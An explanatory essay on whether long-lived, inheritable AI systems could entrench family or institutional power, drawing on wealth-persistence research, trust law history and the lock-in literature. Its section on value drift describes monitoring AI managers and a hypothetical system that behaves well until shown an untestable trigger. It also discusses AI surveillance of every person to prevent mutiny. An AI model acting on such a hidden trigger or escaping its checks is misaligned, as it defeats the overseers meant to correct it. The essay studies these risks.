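# Long-lived AI systems, inherited AI assets and the entrenchment of power across generations

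## What is claimed, and the terms it needs

An AI system does not age, and its owner can copy it, sell it or leave it to heirs. Some economists, lawyers and philosophers argue that owning such systems could let a family, firm, foundation or state keep and enlarge its power for far longer than anyone has before. Most of the argument concerns systems more capable than those of 2026, though some of it concerns trusts and companies that already exist.

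Suppose a founder builds a freight company and over thirty years hands its work to AI systems. They set prices, bargain with suppliers, write the software and choose where to build depots, and the company owns the computers they run on. When she dies, her shares pass into a trust for her children and their descendants. She also leaves the systems instructions never to sell the company, to reinvest most of the profit, to pay each descendant an allowance and to carry no weapons. Human managers who knew her would retire within a couple of decades and be replaced by people with their own plans, but her great-grandchildren would deal with the same AI systems she instructed, or exact copies of them.

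The company is imaginary, but the law already allows some parts of it. Lam, a philosopher who writes on the wishes of the dead, points out that the state enforces conditions in wills, sometimes for many decades, even when every living person affected would rather drop them. US law also allows dynasty trusts, which can hold wealth for someone's descendants forever. Other parts would need a new law or a workaround. For example, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. The founder would therefore need a human board, at least on paper.

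### Six claims in a row

From a company like hers to entrenched power, the argument runs through six claims:

1. The AI systems go on working after their owner's death, with the goals she gave them.
2. Ownership passes to her heirs, or to a trust, in one piece.
3. Copying, and learning shared among the copies, carries the owner into more and more lines of business.
4. The profits compound, so that the holding grows faster than other people's wealth.
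5. The wealth becomes political power.
6. Nothing resets it: no war, tax, rival or spendthrift heir breaks the holding up.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A firm can switch its systems off, and heirs can contest a will. Rivals can run models that are just as good, so that copying a model gives no advantage. Returns can fall as capital accumulates. A rich family can live under a government that taxes it heavily, and a great-grandson can lose the whole fortune.

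The full conclusion needs all six claims, so modest doubts about each one add up. If each claim had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. The earlier claims would still matter if only the later ones failed. For example, a fortune that compounded for two centuries would matter a good deal to people with no share in it, even if it never brought control of a government.

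The record is mixed even for persistence, which looks like the safest of the claims. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the stored form of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. On 5 January 2026 it retired Claude Opus 3. The company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes such retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public. In a passage that Haggstrom quotes in *On model weight preservation*, Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in line with the number of models on offer. Storing a model is cheap, but somebody has to keep paying for it to stay in use. The 2025 promise also depends on Anthropic's survival, and Anthropic could fail like any other company.

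### Weights and copies

The founder's managers are physically a file of numbers and the machines that run it. Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, in which many simple units, called nodes, pass signals to one another. The numbers, called weights, set how strongly one node affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights against examples, which improves the model's abilities. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model many times over.

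A copy is one running instance. Copies are easier to count than agents. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, set in 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and calls in models from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent, because they began identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Swarms of this size already exist, if a developer's claim is accurate. Arbel and colleagues cite the makers of the model Kimi K2.5, who advertise that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

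An executor does not have to solve the puzzle, because the founder leaves a bundle of AI assets. These are things of value tied to an AI system that someone can own and pass on, such as weights, data, computers, accounts, or shares in the firm that holds them. An heir can copy the weights perfectly at almost no cost, but running the copies takes computers and electricity, so the number the family can run depends on how much of both it can pay for.

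Weights also lose much of their value as an inheritance once everyone has them. The NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, points out that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. A single heir who published the weights, through carelessness or idealism, could therefore end the family's exclusive hold on its model, though the family would still have its computers, data and customers.

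### Capital, wages and the capital share

Economists use "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. The founder's weights and computers are capital in the same sense. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers as wages. Trammell and Patel report that it has moved between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries, though it recently reached 44 per cent in US business outside farming.

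A line of arithmetic shows why a dynasty should care about that number. Let *s* be the capital share and *w* the fraction of the country's capital that a family owns. If the family earns the average return and nobody in it works, its part of national income is

*s* × *w*.

With 1 per cent of the capital and a capital share of 30 per cent, the family receives 0.3 per cent of national income. If the capital share rose to 100 per cent, the family would receive 1 per cent. A rising capital share can therefore multiply the family's share of income by at most a little over three. Any further increase has to come from *w*, which rises only if the family saves more of its income than other owners do or earns a higher return. Owning most of a small industry would not be enough either. Two firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, as Trammell and Patel note, but this adds very little to inequality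 because carrots are a tiny part of the economy.

Economists disagree about whether *s* will rise. Paul Krugman recalls that David Ricardo, the early nineteenth-century British economist, came to believe that machinery raised demand for capital and lowered demand for labour, which can lower wages even while total output grows. Economists still disagree about whether Ricardo was right about his own time. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Albrecht stresses that most estimates find firms slow to replace workers with machines. Where that is so, adding capital lowers its return, and the capital share does not keep rising. Trammell and Patel accept that this held in the past, but expect it to stop holding once machines can replace labour throughout the economy.

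The case for a rising *w* is more speculative. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) predicts that AI will favour ever larger pools of capital, with investors merging their money and handing control to a few people or AI agents. The same paper grants that, historically, it has been unclear when large funds do better than small ones. Evidence that AI will give large funds the advantage would have to come from future returns.

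### Lock-in and path dependence

Writers on the subject often call a lasting concentration of power "locked in". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the phrase in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given moment if its outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance afterwards.

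Suppose each of ten families has a 10 per cent chance of controlling a country's ports a thousand years from now. One of them then does something that raises its chance to 91 per cent and leaves the others with 1 per cent each. Control of the ports is now locked in, even though the leading family could still lose. By these probabilities, Finnveden and colleagues mean the forecasts of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like this one, rather than the guesses of people at the time.

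In an older definition, from *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the future locked in when its key aspects are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires saying who might make the change and what options they have. That is awkward for an AI system built to dislike a certain change, since it may be fully able to make the change and still never do so. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes today's opinions for ever from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

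The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. He argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another Forethought essay, that the term suggests change is impossible, whereas in some of the cases he most wants to capture, the people in power could change course but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that is very likely to last doesn't help either. If the United States or China gained lasting dominance over the world, its government might change beyond recognition in later centuries, yet the long-run future could still depend on which of the two had won. And if lock-in means a large fall in uncertainty, there is no clear point at which the fall becomes large enough.

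MacAskill therefore focuses on persistent path dependence. He means effects that could easily not have happened, that can be expected to last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be. The term suits the founder's case because path dependence comes in degrees. Her will might make it somewhat more likely that her family is powerful in 2200, and one can ask how much more likely without deciding whether anything has been locked in.

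These writers have very long periods in mind. Finnveden and colleagues are interested in a lock-in of the world's values that lasts at least millions of years, and a family that held its fortune for five centuries would fall far short of that. MacAskill describes a route from short spans to long ones, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. Rulers who are secure for ten years use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. He is thinking of a world government, and whether a private family could do the same is a separate question.

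### A person, a family, an institution, a set of values

It also matters whether a person, a family or an institution persists. Lock-in of a person means that one individual stays in power, which death has always prevented from lasting. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI system to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Lock-in of a family means that power stays in a line of descent while its members are born and die. According to Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, perpetual trusts, which have no end date, already favour this for wealth. An institution, such as a company, foundation or state, can outlive every family connected with it as long as its offices and rules continue.

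Values can outlast all of these. Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as a situation in which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than was once possible and are very unlikely ever to leave that range. The definition does not depend on who the actors are.

The freight company shows that the founder's family and her wishes can each last without the other. Her descendants might keep their shares for three hundred years but persuade a court, early on, to strike out her instructions. Or the line might die out and the shares pass to a charity, while the AI systems went on refusing to carry weapons, exactly as she had asked.

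### Who is worried, and about what

Growth economists approach the subject through inheritance and saving. Trammell and Patel fear that after full automation, when capital is abundant and production no longer requires human labour, almost everything will end up with those who were richest at the time of the transition, or with their heirs. They do not forecast when that transition might come.

Trust lawyers worry about dead-hand control, the power people keep over property after death through conditions they set while alive. Their complaint predates the AI boom and is based on laws already in force. In 2010 the American Law Institute, an influential body of US lawyers, declared the movement to permit perpetual trusts ill advised (Waggoner, *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control*, 2010). Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, extends the complaint to AI systems that act on a dead person's intentions.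 Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, thinks the law most likely already permits a trust to maintain an AI companion forever.

Researchers on long-run AI risk fear that whoever holds power when advanced AI arrives could fix their values for an extremely long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could be far surer of AI supporters. Finnveden and colleagues claim that such permanence would be feasible, and mostly leave aside how likely it is. These researchers' concerns also differ from those of the lawyers. The American Law Institute objected to the kind of trust that would keep one family rich for a thousand years, even while its members changed their convictions in every generation. Such a trust would trouble MacAskill much less, because he thinks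 the survival of values matters far more than that of any particular person or regime.

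## What has broken up fortunes and institutions until now

The founder's great-grandchildren will inherit a powerful freight company only if nothing breaks it up first, and in the past something usually has. Owners die, and their heirs divide the property, overspend, or rely on incompetent or dishonest managers. Competitors take the customers, and governments tax the estate. Sometimes a war destroys the property or a revolutionary government confiscates it.

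### How a fortune comes apart

When death breaks up a fortune, it usually does so indirectly. It removes the person who knew how to make the money, and it forces a transfer, which lets the heirs divide the property and the state tax it.

Families break up fortunes by dividing them among their children. If the founder and each of her descendants have three children and divide their estates equally, a great-grandchild inherits 1/27 of the original fortune. With thirty years between generations, the fortune must grow by about 3.7 per cent a year, after inflation, tax and spending, to leave each heir as rich as the parent was. With two children each, it must grow by about 2.3 per cent. Marrying into other rich families partly offsets the division. Leaving everything to the eldest child avoids it but disinherits the others.

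Spending and bad management break up fortunes more gradually. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) lists ten drains on an inherited fortune, including investment fees, poor investments, charitable gifts, lawsuits and the heirs' own spending. If the fortune earns 5 per cent a year and each drain costs one percentage point, it shrinks by 5 per cent a year and halves in about 14 years. The one point is an assumption, though, and the 5 per cent return should already account for one of the ten drains, low investment returns. Real losses can be much faster. According to the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, Yoshiaki Tsutsumi of Japan topped *Forbes* magazine's global rich list in 1987 with $20 billion and had $1.2 billion left by 2006.

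New competitors can push a family down the wealth ranking even while its wealth grows. Zheng (2021) split the rise in the share of wealth held by the richest American households between 1982 and 2018 into growth in the fortunes of households already at the top and the arrival of new ones. Arrivals explained about half of the rise over short periods and more than 80 per cent over longer ones.

War and revolution can damage every fortune in a country at once. Arnott and colleagues put the world's stock of capital at about six years' income in the late nineteenth century, and at about two years' income after two world wars and a depression. In Russia in 1917, the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land without compensation, so landowners lost their estates however prudently they had managed them.

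### Families that kept their place

Some advantages nevertheless last for centuries. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched about 800 surnames from a 1427 tax survey of Florence's households to 52,000 people who paid tax in the city in 2011. They estimated the typical earnings and wealth of people with each surname in 1427 and compared them with those of people with the same surname in 2011.

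Barone and Mocetti found an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, meaning that 10 per cent higher earnings among the ancestors went with about 0.4 per cent higher earnings today. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile in 1427 now earn about 5 per cent more than descendants of one at the 10th, and own about 12 per cent more real wealth. When they reassigned the surnames at random a million times, they got an effect this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

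A shared surname does not prove descent, since someone called Franceschi may have moved to Florence in 1850. Families that left the city or died out are also missing from the data. Barone and Mocetti checked the links by giving more weight to rare and typically Florentine names, and this if anything raised the estimates. The effect is probably real but small. The average taxpayer in the sample has real wealth of about 160,000 euros, and 12 per cent of that is about 19,000 euros.

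Persistence looks stronger in England, over a shorter period. Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, used rare surnames to follow wealth at death across five generations. In a longer draft, they started with surnames that no more than 40 people held in 1881 and sorted them by the wealth their holders left between 1858 and 1887. They found an elasticity of 0.43 between fathers and their own children, but about 0.74 between one generation and the next of the richer surname groups.

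They explain the gap with a simple model. A person's measured wealth *w* is the sum of an underlying family status *x* and luck *e*, and only the status passes to the next generation:

*w* = *x* + *e*

*x*(child) = *b* × *x*(parent) + new chance differences.

One father may die rich because of a lucky investment, which predicts little about how his children will do. Across hundreds of people with the same group of surnames, such luck averages out, so the comparison measures *b*, the persistence of underlying status. After four generations, an elasticity of 0.43 leaves about 3 per cent of the original advantage (measured in logarithms), whereas 0.74 leaves about 30 per cent.

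Inheritance tax made little difference in these data. The top rate was 4.1 per cent for people who died between 1858 and 1887 and averaged 69 per cent for those who died between 1960 and 1993, yet the rich surnames fell towards the average no faster when rates were high. This is only weak evidence that such taxes cannot work, because few estates pay the top rate on everything and records of wealth at death omit whatever parents gave away earlier. The finding does suggest that families pass on something besides taxable property, such as education or useful acquaintances.

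### Great fortunes that did not last

Arnott and two colleagues reach a very different conclusion, that dynastic wealth accumulation is a myth. They compared the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans in 1982 with the list for 2014, counting heirs as well as the original members. Only 69 of the 1982 families were still on the list, and they held 39 per cent of its wealth. On average, the families on any year's list held less than half of the listed wealth 23 years later. All three researchers worked at investment firms, and they wrote the paper to refute the economist Thomas Piketty's prediction that inherited wealth will come to dominate.

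Dropping off the list is a poor measure of ruin, however. The fortune needed for a place rose about eightfold after inflation over those 32 years, so a family that entered at the bottom and multiplied its wealth sevenfold would have dropped off. Even so, most families did worse than they could have. Arnott and colleagues calculate that an ordinary mix of shares and bonds returned 11 per cent a year above inflation, which would have multiplied a fortune about 28 times if its owners had spent nothing and paid no tax.

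The turnover has also slowed. In *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, Fernholz and Hagler (2024) linked relatives on the lists from 1985 to 2020 and measured how closely families' ranks in one year matched their ranks five years later. The correlation rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, and fewer new families entered the top 50 and top 100. Fernholz and Hagler acknowledge that better record-keeping at *Forbes* might account for some of this.

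The surname studies and the *Forbes* studies reach different conclusions mainly because the surname studies test whether descendants of the rich are better off than average, while the *Forbes* studies test whether they are still among the few hundred richest people in the country. Both patterns appear in the English data, where families with rich surnames stayed better off than average but lost their fortunes. The typical holder of a rich surname left about 187 times the typical person's wealth in the first generation and less than four times in the fifth. By the fourth generation, the group's average had fallen below the 80th percentile. The loss of the fortune matters more for the claim about entrenched power, because a family that is merely better off than its neighbours cannot buy up an industry or intimidate a government.

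### Land that nobody could sell

Rich families have long tried to protect their estates from these dangers. In England the main device was the fee tail, or entail, which a statute of 1285 made possible. A landowner granted land to someone and "the heirs of his body", and it then passed to the eldest child in each generation. Whoever held the land could live on it and collect the rents, but could not sell it free of the descendants' claims. The entail therefore kept the estate from being divided among the children or sold by a spendthrift. As Cronan recounts, much of the land in England was entailed by the fifteenth century. Owners could not easily mortgage it or swap it for other land, and had little reason to improve it.

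The courts then accepted a trick called the common recovery, and by 1472 the judges had made it clear that it worked. The landholder arranged for a friend to sue him, claiming a better title to the land. The landholder called on a third man to defend the title, and the third man lost the case. The friend won the land free of the entail and handed it back. The heirs were entitled to land of equal value from the third man, but he owned none.

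Families answered with the strict settlement. When the heir married, he gave up his future claim to the land in return for a right to use it during his life, and the land would pass next to his unborn son. As a result, no adult ever held the kind of interest that a friend could sue for. But the family had to repeat the arrangement in every generation, so it depended on each son's consent. Many American states abolished the entail after the Revolution. Thomas Jefferson had complained that it defrauded creditors, discouraged improvement and made children disobedient. England ended the entail as a legal form of landownership in 1925.

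### Two experiments with compound interest

Other planners relied on compound interest. In 1789 Benjamin Franklin added a clause to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young married craftsmen at 5 per cent. He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the other £31,000 to grow to £4,061,000 over another century. That was about $18 million at the exchange rate of his time.

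When the two centuries ended in 1990, Boston's fund held roughly $4.5 million and Philadelphia's roughly $2 million. Apprenticeship had declined, leaving fewer of the borrowers Franklin had in mind, and some borrowers failed to repay. Both cities started with the same sum and the same instructions, so much of the gap probably comes from how their managers lent and invested. Franklin's plan still did better than most. Both funds survived, and Boston used money from the first century to found a technical school.

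When the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left most of his fortune, about £600,000 as well as land, to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. The senior male descendants of his three sons would then share it. Contemporaries predicted it would grow to between £19 million and well over £100 million, and worried about what one family might do with it. The courts upheld the will, but Parliament passed the Accumulations Act 1800 to stop anyone from copying it. The Act confined accumulation to a few short periods, such as 21 years after the giver's death.

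The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, but the trust hardly grew. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Adam Hirsch reports that it ended after 63 years worth only slightly more than at the start. At 5 per cent a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £13 million in that time. Hirsch observes that instructions to accumulate money invite lawsuits, which reduce the capital even when they fail. The heirs had good reason to sue, because the will kept them waiting for a fortune that most of them would never receive.

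### Mortmain

A monastery has no heirs to quarrel over its land. In medieval England, this lack of heirs was a problem for the king and the great lords, who collected much of their income when tenants died. They took a payment when an heir inherited, managed the land and kept its profits while the heir was a child, and took the land back if the family died out. None of this could happen with a monastery, so any land that a pious landowner gave it stopped producing this income.

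Religious houses could hold land indefinitely because, unlike individual owners, they did not die. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, from the old legal French for "dead hand". An English statute of 1279 forbade new gifts of land to religious houses, on pain of forfeiture, though kings later sold exemptions. The law slowed the growth of church estates but did not break up what the monasteries already held. Henry VIII did that between 1536 and 1540 by dissolving the monasteries and taking their land.

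Hirsch notes that the old restrictions on charitable bodies no longer exist. But courts change the terms of a charitable trust when they become impossible or impractical to carry out, and he concludes that such trusts keep their founders' names for much longer than they follow their founders' wishes.

### Which checks need people to die, or to work

The freight company resembles a monastery in some ways, since its AI managers need never retire and could keep their knowledge of the business from one generation to the next. That would weaken the checks that work through human staff. Loyal and competent systems would not embezzle, leave for a rival or drift from the founder's instructions as Franklin's lenders might have done. A badly built system, however, could repeat one mistake in every depot. If a trust put the AI managers in charge of the allowances, they could also refuse an heir who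 wanted to spend the capital.

Division among heirs and inheritance tax both depend on the owner's death, so replacing the managers with AI systems affects neither. To avoid them, the founder needs a legal owner that does not die, such as a perpetual trust, and legislators decide whether to allow one. Competitors and foreign armies can break up a fortune even if nobody in the family dies and nobody in the company makes a mistake. A rival with cheaper lorries, for example, could take the company's customers however faithfully the company's AI systems carried out the founder's instructions. Revolution is a mixed case, because governments often fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying, and machines might go on obeying.

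## How an AI system could outlast its owners

The founder's plan depends on her AI managers still following her instructions after everyone who knew her has died. The most detailed case that this could work is *AGI and Lock-in*, the Forethought paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They make three claims, all of which assume that AGI already exists. First, people could store detailed goals far into the future without losing any information. Second, people could build institutions, staffed by AI systems, that pursued those goals competently until something outside stopped them. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

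A freight company could use the storage and the AI staff, but it would not command the world's armies. It would be subject to courts and face competitors, and both matter at almost every step.

### Storing what the founder wanted

A will is a poor record of what someone wanted. "Carry no weapons" clearly covers rifles, but it is less clear whether it covers drone motors or food for an army. The founder's lawyers could add pages of examples and still miss the cases that come up in 2090. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about the Bible. Its authors have influenced people for many centuries, but they did not write down enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create.

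The proposed solution is to store a mind instead of a text. An AI system could question the founder at length about borderline cases and keep a large record of her other opinions to help predict her answers. The company would then store the system's weights, and someone could start it up and ask it whenever a hard case arose. An emulation of the founder's brain would preserve more of her, if it became possible to make one.

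A stored mind is still a file, and files decay as disks fail and stray errors turn a 0 into a 1. Engineers protect files by storing extra information. In the simplest scheme they keep three copies of every digit and go with the majority. If each copy has a chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*².

If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million, and with five copies it falls to about one in a hundred million. Better codes give the same protection with much less extra storage. For long files, the noisy-channel theorem implies that the chance of error can be made as small as anyone likes while the storage grows only by a small constant factor.

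Calculations can go wrong too, and a similar method protects them. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer is used in the next step. The duplication needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step job needs about twice as much as a million-step job.

### Ten sites and one bankruptcy

No code can save a file from a fire that destroys the whole building, so the company would also keep copies in different places. Suppose it has ten sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing its copy in any year. The losses are independent, and at the end of each year the company replaces any lost copy from a surviving one. The file disappears only if all ten sites fail in the same year, which has a probability of

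0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

Even over a million years, the chance of losing the file would be about one in a hundred trillion. This depends heavily on replacing lost copies. Without replacements, the chance of losing all ten copies would be about 1 per cent after one century and 94 per cent after five.

It depends even more on independence. Suppose that in any year there is also a chance *c* of a single event that destroys all ten copies. The yearly chance of losing everything is then

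*c* + (1 − *c*) × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ *c*.

If *c* is one in 10,000, the risk is ten thousand trillion times as high as before, and the company has about a 5 per cent chance of losing the file within five centuries. An eleventh site would reduce the 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²² but would not change *c*.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that only small hardware faults can fairly be assumed to be independent. They conclude that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy a system whose owner had spread it widely enough. They worry little about natural catastrophes, citing Toby Ord's estimate that these have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people across the world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, but machines with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could do without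 crops.

Intelligent action is a much bigger danger to a private company, and it need not be global. If one trust owns all ten sites, a single bankruptcy or court order could close them all. If they run the same software, one hacker or faulty update could corrupt every copy before anyone noticed. Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights is similarly vulnerable because it lasts only as long as the company. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Anthropic commit to having others preserve the weights if the company fails. The founder could likewise leave copies with unrelated custodians in several countries. That would reduce *c*, but each extra custodian would add to the risk of a leak.

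### When learning changes the goals

Even perfect storage would not keep the managers' behaviour constant. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program written to learn will change as it runs. The managers have to learn about new roads, customers and laws, and anything they learn might change their goals.

The danger would be small if an AI system kept its goals separately from its other knowledge, for example as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, because the company could protect the formula and let the rest change. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people, the only general intelligences so far, do not seem to work this way. Human values seem to consist of many intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought, which experience can shift. A goal's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. If the managers came to regard hacking software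 as a weapon, the founder's ban would cover goods she had never thought about.

Training a neural network on new material can damage its older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Commercial models in 2026 mostly avoid this problem because their weights stay fixed after release unless someone trains them again. A business can give a model notes and records of earlier work without changing its weights. An AI manager that learned from its work for fifty years without losing its skills or its instructions would be new.

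Finnveden and two colleagues propose a check that uses the stored original. Suppose that in 2090 the updated managers want to carry parts for police robots. The company starts several copies of the system the founder approved and gives each a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order. The copies also advise on what the others should be told, then compare verdicts. If, after a fair summary of the managers' reasoning, the copies are confident that the plan breaks a rule the founder never wanted broken, the managers have probably drifted. If the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, the case is unclear, and the company can choose a safe option, such as turning down the contract.

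Starting up the original for every delivery would be impractical, so routine work needs safeguards that take less effort. The company could reset some managers to a well-tested state every night. Others might need years of experience to do their jobs, so less experienced copies could watch them and block anything dangerous. The company could also stage crises to see how each manager behaves.

Some tests are impossible to stage, however. An AI manager could, for example, behave well until someone shows it the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. The testers cannot find those primes, so they cannot create the situation, but the manager could check them with a single multiplication. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it meets an input that nobody could have tested, or inspecting its internal workings for signs of such a plan. They are unsure how well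 anyone will be able to read the internals of future systems.

A more serious difficulty is that the original must learn too. Before it can judge the contract for police robots, someone must explain what the robots do, what the law now requires and how the world has changed since the founder's death. These lessons could change its values just as they changed the managers'. Using several copies helps if their values drift in random directions, because a majority vote cancels random errors. But the copies began with identical weights, so one persuasive argument might move them all the same way, just as one bankruptcy could affect all ten sites. They would then approve the contract unanimously, and the vote would not reveal that their values had changed.

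A cautious institution could keep its systems away from any information that could destabilize them. It could give up philosophy, or in the extreme case halt technological progress, so that no new dilemmas arose. This might work for a government with no rivals, but a freight company that refused to learn about new vehicles would soon lose its customers to competitors.

Competition also makes it harder to build loyal managers. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and his co-authors think solving a fairly simple version of this problem would be enough for lock-in, partly because a dominant institution could ban rival systems and take as long as it liked to study its own. The founder's company could not ban rival systems, and it would lose business if its careful methods made it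 slow or expensive.

### Doubts about stability

The claim about millions of years depends on the institution having no serious rivals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could use AI systems for all essential work, so that a strike or mutiny could not bring it down. It could also assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced processors, which together may match a human brain in computing power, cost about $10 an hour. That is about $88,000 a year per person, or $880 if computing became a hundred times cheaper. There were far too few processors in 2022 to watch everyone this way, but the researchers think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

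They consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain that AI systems would stay faithful. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but admit they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether.

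The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would bring stability. His 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, reviews MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which predicts that immortal AI could fix its makers' values for ever. Hanson replies that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, and their values often change a great deal. Software does not age either, but programmers keep changing it, and it "rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that AI systems will keep their values in a separate, protected part. And long-lived agents can go on competing with one another, so a long life does not by itself give anyone control of the world. Hanson thinks MacAskill's prediction depends on one AI system overtaking everyone else very suddenly, which Hanson has long considered unlikely.

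*AGI and Lock-in* answers part of Hanson's objection. Its argument does not require goals to be in a separate part of the system, and it relies on stored originals and constant checks as well as long life. Firms and nations also change partly because new people keep joining them, which AI staff could prevent. The example of software is harder to dismiss. A program from 1995 may survive perfectly on a disk and still be useless because the machines and other programs it needs have changed. Its owners then have to modify or replace it, and doing either could change other things too. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against an institution that has to keep up with rivals, such as the founder's company.

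### How long models last now

Developers currently replace their models within a few years at most, and sometimes within months. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, in late April, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-5.5*. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gives 14 October as the date GPT-5.5 was due to leave ChatGPT and two related products, less than six months after its release. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

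Businesses can keep using a model for longer. They mostly connect their own software to it through an interface called an API, where GPT-5.5 was to remain available. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of API withdrawals, sets 11 December 2026 as the last day for the original GPT-5, 16 months after its release in August 2025. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised versions, but may give only two weeks for a preview model. It can also withdraw models sooner for safety or legal reasons. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated machines that keep a model running after its official end, so a rich owner could use it for longer.

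Companies retire old models partly to free up machines for newer ones. According to it-daily's *Easing Compute Capacity Constraints*, this is why OpenAI decided to remove two older models, GPT-4.5 and o3, from ChatGPT in the summer of 2026. Anthropic has made one exception for Claude Opus 3, which was released in March 2024 and formally retired 22 months later. The model remains available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service, and to API customers on request, but the company does not promise to do the same for every model.

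If the founder only rented her managers, her instructions could therefore outlive the systems meant to follow them by a century or more. Training a rented model on her own business would not prevent this. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its service for training custom versions of its models to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. OpenAI will run their custom versions only until it retires the models they are based on. The founder would need to own her managers' weights to control how long they last.

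She would also need computers, which lose value quickly. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates from 2015 and 2017 that the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, or 16 to 43 per cent a year. A ten-year-old processor would have to compete with new ones that did the same work for between a sixth and a three-hundredth of its original price. Shortages can keep old processors valuable for a while. Prices may also fall more slowly in future, because today's chip designs are approaching physical limits.

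### A line of successors

A single model is unlikely to run the company for a century, but a series of models might, with each helping to build the next. The founder's instructions would then have to survive every handover. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a rule that might achieve this, as part of a discussion of how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Under this rule, if AI system *n* carries a guarantee against helping with such an attack, it would also refuse to help build system *n* + 1 unless the new system carried the same guarantee. If the founder's company used this rule, no AI manager would help to train a replacement that was willing to carry weapons.

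Small risks add up over many handovers. Suppose that the company adopts a new model every two years, and that each handover has an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping the ban on weapons intact. After a century and 50 handovers, the chance that the ban survives is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 per cent.

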